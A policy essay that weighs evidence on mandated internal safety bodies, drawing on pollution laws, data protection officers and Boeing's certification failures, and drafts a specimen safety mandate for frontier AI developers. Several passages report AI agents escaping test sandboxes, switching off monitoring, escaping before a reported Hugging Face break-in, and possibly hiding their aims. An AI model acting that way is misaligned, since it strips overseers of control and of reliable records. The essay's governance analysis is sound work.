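In the 1990s, 14 American states made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and plan to use less. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes at just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. This is fairly good evidence that the laws caused the improvement, because a plant can't choose its state's laws the way a bank can choose its risk officer. But the states that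 passed them may have differed in other ways, such as how much their voters cared about pollution.

The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that reported releases can go up or down depending on how well regulators can verify them. Some of the fall that Bennear found could therefore be due to plants reporting less honestly.

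Massachusetts didn't require factories to carry out their plans, yet about 80% of those surveyed said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Toxic chemicals cost money to buy and dispose of, so a plan to use less of them can pay for itself. An AI developer might likewise carry out the parts of its plan that pay for themselves and leave the work on loss of control undone.

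Evidence on data protection officers is weaker. In 2023, 25 European authorities surveyed organisations and their officers and received more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the skills they needed and worked without instructions from management. The authorities also found that some officers had too few resources, no access to top management, or a second job that conflicted with the first. Belgium's authority had fined one company €50,000 in 2020 because its officer also ran compliance, risk management and internal audit. The survey didn't measure whether people's data became safer, and respondents may have been reluctant to admit failings to their own regulator.

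Nobody has measured the effect of Article 41, and doing so will be hard because the first large platforms all had to comply in August 2023, which left no similar platforms to compare them with. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120m for X in December 2025, concerned advertising records, researchers' access to data and misleading verification badges, so it is little evidence of whether compliance officers have any influence.

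The FAA's mandate for safety management systems explains little of aviation's excellent safety record. According to a joint government and industry group, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, well before the FAA required these systems. A 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, covering several high-risk industries, concluded that such systems did appear to reduce accidents, but that there were few good evaluations and no way to tell which parts of a system mattered most.

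### Compliance for show

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued in 2003 that many internal compliance structures are cosmetic. American law often treats a company more leniently if it has a compliance structure. Since 1991, for instance, federal sentencing guidelines have reduced the fines of convicted companies that had an effective compliance programme. But a court can't easily tell an effective programme from one that is only well documented. Krawiec saw little evidence that these structures reduced misconduct, and thought that companies were buying legal protection and a good reputation. If so, the public gets too little deterrence and also pays, through higher prices, for ineffective training sessions and codes of conduct. Lawyers and consultants benefit from this system because they sell the programmes.

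The Dodd-Frank results fit her argument quite well. The average bank used the word "risk" 322 times in its annual filings in 2015, up from 170 in 2005, but the compulsory committees had no visible effect on risk itself. The factories in Bennear's study fit it less well, since they seem to have changed what they did. One difference is that the pollution laws made plants study particular chemicals in particular processes, which is harder to do just for show than setting up a committee.

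Her criticism applies most strongly to laws that reward a company for having a structure. The legal defence in California's original SB 813 is closer to what worried her than a plain duty to have a safety body would be.

### Boeing's engineers

Boeing is a harder case for supporters of internal bodies, because some of its engineers had the authority to approve designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegates this work to manufacturers' employees because it doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner. Boeing paid these employees and, from 2009, also chose them. When the FAA began certifying the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing was handling 79 of 91.

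The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing made it more powerful during flight testing. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed.

A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing didn't give the FAA the test result. In several cases, employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about a problem and didn't report it to the agency. Some objected inside the company but didn't get an adequate design change.

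In Boeing's own 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. An international panel of regulators also found signs of undue pressure in 2019. The FAA office overseeing their work had about 45 staff for roughly 1,500 authorised Boeing employees.

In response, Congress made it illegal in December 2020 for managers to interfere with the authorised employees and gave the FAA a say in their appointment. Boeing reorganised the unit. In February 2024 an expert panel found that the new structure left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still influence salaries and decide who would be furloughed first. The experts also found that many employees didn't understand Boeing's safety management system, which the company had adopted voluntarily. A few weeks earlier, a door-sized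 section of fuselage had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts.

Delegating certification to manufacturers doesn't always fail. Their employees have helped to certify American aircraft for decades, during which flying became far safer. At Boeing, however, the employees who could refuse approval depended for their pay on managers who needed that approval, and the regulator had too few staff to notice what it wasn't being told.

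### Do AI developers meet the same conditions?

The better results come from industries where the harm was measurable, small failures were common enough to learn from, and both the regulator and the firm had people who understood the problem. AI developers meet some of these conditions.

Measuring harm is the weakest point for AI. A factory can count pounds of a chemical, and airlines agree on what a crash is, but none of OpenAI's rivals counts losses of control by the same definition, so nobody knows whether its 80 incidents are a lot. A regulator needs a good measure of harm to find out whether a mandate has failed, though the example of banks shows that having one isn't enough for a mandate to succeed.

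AI agents now have many small failures, such as breaking out of a test environment or switching off monitoring, that leave records engineers can study. American aviation's confidential reporting system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and airlines and regulators learn from one another's mistakes. AI developers have no equivalent system, though they could build one. It would be much less useful for some of the worst risks, because there is no steady supply of small, harmless biological attacks to learn from, and a model that is good at hiding its aims may produce no minor incidents.

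A regulator of frontier AI would have a large advantage over food and chemical inspectors because it would oversee far fewer companies. The American rules on chemical accidents that Coglianese and Lazer describe covered more than 25,000 workplaces. There are about five frontier developers, so a body the size of Britain's AISI, which has about 100 technical staff, could assign 20 people to each. Those staff would need legal access and enough skill to challenge a developer's plan as well as check that the developer followed it, whereas the meat inspectors could only check that a plan was followed.

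The small number of firms makes a mandate's effect harder to study. If a law applied to all five developers at once, nobody could repeat Bennear's comparison, and supporters and critics might still disagree about the law's effect ten years later.

Mandated safety bodies may be easier to staff than the small size of the AI safety field suggests, at least for some of the work. Within a year of the GDPR taking effect, a professional association estimated that 500,000 organisations had registered a data protection officer, so a mandate can create a profession quickly. Many of those officers were lawyers or managers who learned the rules on the job. People with similar backgrounds could check whether an AI company ran the tests it promised. But judging whether a test for deception is valid takes years of research experience, so a mandate couldn't quickly produce people qualified to do it.

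Banking and aviation may also be the wrong comparisons for the most severe risks. Stix and colleagues compared AI with several dangerous industries and judged that it most resembles work with pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, because the harm can be fast, widespread and irreversible. Regulators in those fields rely less on the firm's own judgement. An American laboratory must register with the government before it may keep any of the most dangerous pathogens, and the people who handle them need security clearance. The laboratory must also name a "responsible official" with the authority to make sure it follows the rules, so the law still relies partly on someone inside the laboratory.

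## What would a mandate have to specify?

A law that requires a laboratory to name a "responsible official" must also specify who chooses that person, what they may see and what they may stop. A law requiring safety institutions at frontier AI developers would have to specify the same things, and one bad choice can undo the others. For example, a safety body's veto achieves little if the chief executive can replace its members just before a launch.

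### Which developers?

Computing power is the easiest criterion to apply, because a company knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. But a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models trained with over 10²⁶ operations would grow from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 would be well behind the frontier. Better training methods can also produce a dangerous model below the threshold. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) would therefore let the regulator decide case by case whether to cover models trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, looking for signs such as a focus on advanced hacking. A startup in that range couldn't be sure in advance whether the law applied to it.

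Revenue thresholds protect small companies. Under the Great American AI Act, the draft bill from June 2026, all frontier developers would report incidents, but only those with more than $500m in revenue would need a published framework and audits, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Revenue is a poor guide to the risks that arise before release. A company with $5bn from investors and no product could be automating AI research while having no revenue. A threshold based on spending on AI research would cover that company. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) suggests such spending as one criterion.

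Capability is closest to what legislators care about, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone builds and tests it, so capability works better for adding exceptional cases than as the main rule.

The burden on smaller developers depends mostly on where the threshold is. A ten-person safety body, at the earlier guess of $2m per person, costs $20m a year. That is 4% of a company's revenue if it takes in $500m a year, and less than 0.1% of what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. Thomas argues that compliance costs hardly matter to companies whose models already cost billions. This is true for the leaders but not for a startup in Ayobami's discretionary range, which would do better to share an outside reviewer with similar companies.

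### Which bodies, and who can remove their members?

A law can list the jobs that somebody must do, or it can prescribe the bodies that do them. A list of jobs leaves companies free to organise themselves, but California's is so loose that almost any arrangement satisfies it. Prescribed bodies are easier to enforce, but the law may end up requiring one company's structure long after it is out of date. A law modelled on OpenAI's structure in 2023, for example, might now require every developer to have a Superalignment team, which OpenAI itself disbanded in 2024. The European code lists the jobs and describes one structure that counts as good enough, which seems the best compromise available.

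An expiry date also helps keep the rules from becoming fixed. The American draft's transparency and audit requirements would lapse three years after enactment. But good researchers may not want a job whose legal basis could expire in three years, and a company that dislikes the rules might wait for them to lapse.

Appointments need rules because companies can replace the head of a safety team without announcing it. OpenAI moved the first head of its Preparedness team to other work in July 2024, and his successor stepped down in 2025. OpenAI announced neither change, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The simplest remedy is to require disclosure, but that would come after the person has left the post. Requiring the board's approval for a removal would protect the head from the chief executive, unless the two agreed. Requiring the regulator's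 consent would give more protection, but officials would have to judge someone whose work they rarely see, and an incompetent head could be very hard to remove.

### Access and the power to delay

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposes that outside auditors work on site from the start of a model's development. They would be able to inspect the model's internals and train it further, which can reveal abilities that ordinary tests miss. It would be strange for a developer's own safety body to have less access, though wider access raises the risk of leaks.

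The body might advise, delay or veto. A veto gives management the most reason to fill the body with agreeable people, and members may be too frightened of the cost to use it. A delay of two weeks, after which the directors must decide in writing, is easier to use. On the earlier assumption that a month's delay costs 5% of a month's revenue, two weeks would cost Anthropic about $140m. The body would need a good reason to impose that cost, but it might still be willing to do so. The power has to cover training and internal use as well as release.

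Ayobami would leave less to judgement. His regulator would publish examples of what a model can do at each of four risk levels, and set the consequences of each level in advance. At level 3, a company couldn't deploy the model without adequate protections, and at level 4 it couldn't develop it further. One level 3 example is a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Fixed rules leave less room for argument on launch day, but the examples will need frequent revision.

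### A third of the research budget?

A mandate might also set minimum resources, because a body with strong powers but very few staff is still weak. In the best-known proposal, published in *Science* in 2024, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on a list of open problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use".

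The list is broad and includes honesty, tests for dangerous capabilities, understanding how models work inside, robustness in unfamiliar situations, and reflecting the values of many populations. The paper calls a third "comparable" to spending on capabilities, which is true only if capabilities also get about a third and the rest goes to something else. It does not calculate how much research would be enough.

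A third would still be a very large change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, based on one week of best-effort labels. The company would need to multiply that share by more than five, and it couldn't add experienced safety researchers as quickly. If every developer tried to expand this fast, much of the money would go to hiring people away from AISI, METR and universities.

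Developers could also reach the target by relabeling existing work. Suppose a company uses 6% of its research compute for safety, 12% to train models to follow instructions, 9% to reduce factual errors and 7% to find security flaws in its own code. It could, with some justification, classify all four as safety research and report 34%.

| Floor | What it is meant to guarantee | How a developer could relabel its way to it |
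|---|---|---|
| Spending | Money for people, equipment and outside work | Charge the safety team market prices for chips that the company rents cheaply |
| Staff | Enough people to test and object | Retitle engineers who train models for customers; count temporary fellows and content moderators |
| Compute | Capacity for experiments on large models | Count instruction training and routine monitoring; offer old chips or unpopular hours |

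Monitoring alone could satisfy a fairly demanding compute floor. OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20% overhead. If it covered everything, it would use a sixth of the company's compute, enough to meet a 15% floor without any safety research experiments.

Compute is still the easiest of the three for an outsider to measure. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder, partly because good safety research can make models more capable. Companies also don't keep accounts that separate the two. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

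Gan built a mathematical model of a regulator that must set compute shares before it knows how safety research works. In the main case, with little room to cut services to customers, the chosen rule could leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice would. Learning whether safety work also advances capabilities removed that error, but learning whether safety research was unproductive didn't reduce it. The inputs are assumptions about one scenario, so I put no weight on the 5.9 figure. But the result suggests that legislators should spend less time debating the percentage and more time debating what counts as safety work.

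A better minimum would count only the resources that the head of the safety body controls. A company will be much less willing to let that person decide whether its instruction training runs than to relabel the training as safety work. Five per cent of research compute under the head's control might be worth more than a third that is only labelled as safety compute.

The law should also specify where the compute for safety research comes from. If the floor is a share of total compute, a developer could meet it by serving fewer customers while its capability research continues at full speed. Defining the floor as a share of research compute avoids this.

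### Reports, penalties and relocation

The safety body could send its reports to the directors and the regulator on the same day, so that management can't soften one version. The reports would be less candid, since they could end up in a lawsuit. To counter this, a law could shield companies from penalties for problems that the body finds and reports promptly, and penalise only those that hide problems or don't fix them.

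A mandate could make executives personally liable for knowingly giving the body false information. American chief executives already certify their companies' accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Making the head of safety liable for every accident would make less sense, because the few qualified people would refuse the job or delay everything to protect themselves.

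The American draft's penalties are larger than those in the state laws. A developer that failed its audit duties or made material misrepresentations would owe up to $1m a day (Roll Call, 2026), and courts could issue injunctions (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). That maximum is about half a per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. NetChoice, an industry group that broadly supports the bill, objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". Thomas would let a regulator suspend a model. Suspension costs a company far more than the fine, but it also hurts customers who have built products on the model, so a regulator may prefer to block the next release.

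Companies may respond that they will move. California attracted $366bn of AI-related venture capital in 2026, more than all the other states combined, according to a report cited by the L.A. Times. A developer that left would move away from its investors and, more importantly, from many of the people it wants to hire. Few companies would leave to avoid a $20m safety body, though some might to avoid a year's delay. A company could more easily keep its staff where they are and train its models abroad, so a mandate should apply to any developer that employs researchers or sells models in the jurisdiction, wherever it trains them.

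### A specimen mandate

The six clauses below are the author's illustration. No legislature is considering them, and the numbers are starting points for an argument.

1. *Coverage.* The law applies to any developer that spends more than $1bn a year on AI research and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The regulator may add another developer, with written reasons, if its model shows a listed dangerous capability.
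2. *Safety body.* The developer must have a safety body whose head reports to a committee of non-executive directors. The committee must approve any decision to appoint, remove or transfer the head, to dissolve or divide the body, or to move more than a quarter of its staff within a year. The developer must give the regulator 30 days' notice, which the regulator publishes when the change takes effect.
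3. *Resources.* The head controls at least 5% of research compute and a staff budget that the committee sets each year. The developer must report to the regulator any request for resources that it refuses.
4. *Access and delay.* The body may examine any model, training record or monitoring log, and question any employee. It may delay further training, internal use or release of a model by up to 14 days, after which the committee decides in writing.
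5. *Staff.* Before dismissing anyone who works on safety and has raised a written concern in the past year, the developer must give that person and the committee written reasons. The committee has ten working days to review them. The developer may suspend the person's access meanwhile.
6. *Outside check and penalties.* Each year an evaluator from the regulator's list examines whether the body works. The evaluator may interview any employee in private. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, and the regulator may block releases until the developer complies. Executives are personally liable for knowingly misleading the body.

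### Testing the specimen on 2026

If the *Financial Times*' account of the Preparedness reorganisation is right, clause 2 would have required the company to delay and disclose the change, but would not have forbidden it. Thirty days' notice at the end of July would have postponed the decision to the end of August. METR had released its report on the Hugging Face break-in by then, so the directors could have read it before the decision.

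On OpenAI's account, the effect of clause 2 depends on what the company had registered as its safety body. If that was the whole safety department, Preparedness would be one unit within it, and moving a few senior people would not trigger the clause. A tighter clause could protect each unit, but then a company would need its directors' approval even for small moves, such as reassigning four biologists. Clause 2 is stricter about the reporting line, and would have forbidden the July arrangement in which the head of safety reports to research executives, unless OpenAI gave the statutory job to someone else.

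Clause 5 would have delayed at least one of the October dismissals until about the middle of the month, and the company would have had to give its reasons to the employee and the committee. Tomek Korbak says he had raised safety concerns for months, so he would qualify if he had put one in writing. Mikita Balesni's draft proposal on monitoring would probably count too, but Jasmine Wang's signature on a public letter might not. The company could still have dismissed the researchers if the committee accepted that they had mishandled secrets, and a guard could still have walked Korbak out of the building on the first day. According to his post in Indian Express, he learned in a meeting with the company's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him. A law that protected only the head of safety would not have helped him, so the directors have to be responsible for the review.

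The specimen would have allowed the evaluator pilot, since companies could still run extra studies. But OpenAI couldn't have used the pilot to satisfy clause 6, because the company chose which employees Apollo could interview. ITPro reports that OpenAI has said the pilot supports its commitments under the White House accord. The accord is worded loosely enough for that to be plausible, and a statute with the same wording would have the same weakness.

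### Liability, licences, audits and mutual regulation

Liability requires the least from legislators, because courts decide afterwards whether a company was careless. But it is slow, as California's case shows. The state sued OpenAI four months after the break-in, alleging that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An internal body with the right to stop the test might have acted on those signs the same day. For harms that a company can pay for, strong liability could replace a mandate, because it would give the company its own reasons to employ good safety staff. It can't replace one for catastrophes. Thomas points out that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500m, which would cover 0.005% of the $10tn accident in the earlier example.

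Licensing comes closest to replacing an internal body. If a regulator could refuse permission to train or release a model, the company's internal structure would matter less, and managers couldn't reorganise the regulator. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and they want developers to make safety cases. They also doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate such models themselves. For now, licensing would therefore still need an internal body to gather most of the evidence, and a regulator would do well to ask whether its staff were free to report unfavourable results.

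Relying only on external audits is cheaper and suits small developers. The American draft would have auditors verify compliance twice a year, but a company could often launch one or two models between visits. External auditors can do the work of an internal audit unit, but a company still needs its own staff to notice if agents are leaving the sandbox between visits.

Thomas proposes that developers regulate one another under government supervision, as American stockbrokers do. Brokers must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules, inspects members and can expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. For AI, Congress would require developers to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would regulate them under a new agency. Minor rule changes would take effect at once, but the agency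 would have a period in which to suspend them. Developers' fees would pay for staff at market wages.

Mutual regulation would deal directly with racing, because every member would have to meet the same standard and competition law wouldn't stop them from agreeing on it. It would also put people who understand the models in charge of the details. But while FINRA has more than 3,000 members, an AI version might have a dozen, each with a seat on the board, and they could quietly agree to demand little of one another. Thomas would add independent directors and an agency willing to intervene. Even then, mutual regulation would mainly replace a government rule-writer. It could set a minimum for each company's safety spending, as Thomas suggests, but somebody in the company would still have to do the safety work.

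### How could a regulator tell a working institution from a nominal one?

It takes years to judge a safety body by whether it has ever stopped anything. Suppose a good safety body has reason to delay one major release in ten. Over two years and six releases, there is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that it delays none of them, and its record would then look the same as that of a body that approves every release without reading the evidence.

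A regulator could learn more from smaller events. It could check whether the body opened the test logs before approving a launch, how often management refused its requests, how long a warning took to reach the directors, and whether people who objected still got promoted. Standard reporting formats, which Ayobami recommends, would let the regulator compare developers.

The regulator could run the planted-flaw test described earlier without warning, because box-ticking is hardest when the test is a surprise. Every developer would get the same 20 flaws. That is enough to identify a safety body as weak if it finds only two, but too few to rank the others, because a score of 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

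The regulator would need the right to interview staff without their managers present, to read records on the company's premises, and to see unreleased models. It would also need people who can tell when an explanation is nonsense. A hundred of them at $1m each would cost $100m a year. If five developers split the bill, Anthropic's share would be less than three hours of its revenue. Hiring these people would be harder than paying for them, because the safety bodies want the same people. A new regulator might have to start with one or two developers and add the rest as it trained staff.

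A mandate could also do harm if companies advertise that they have a statutory safety body, because customers, investors and legislators might then worry less than they should. The law can reduce this risk by offering no certificate and no defence in court to companies that comply. It can also require every published report to begin by listing what the evaluator couldn't examine. The list would often be embarrassing, and readers would probably learn more from it than from the report's conclusion.
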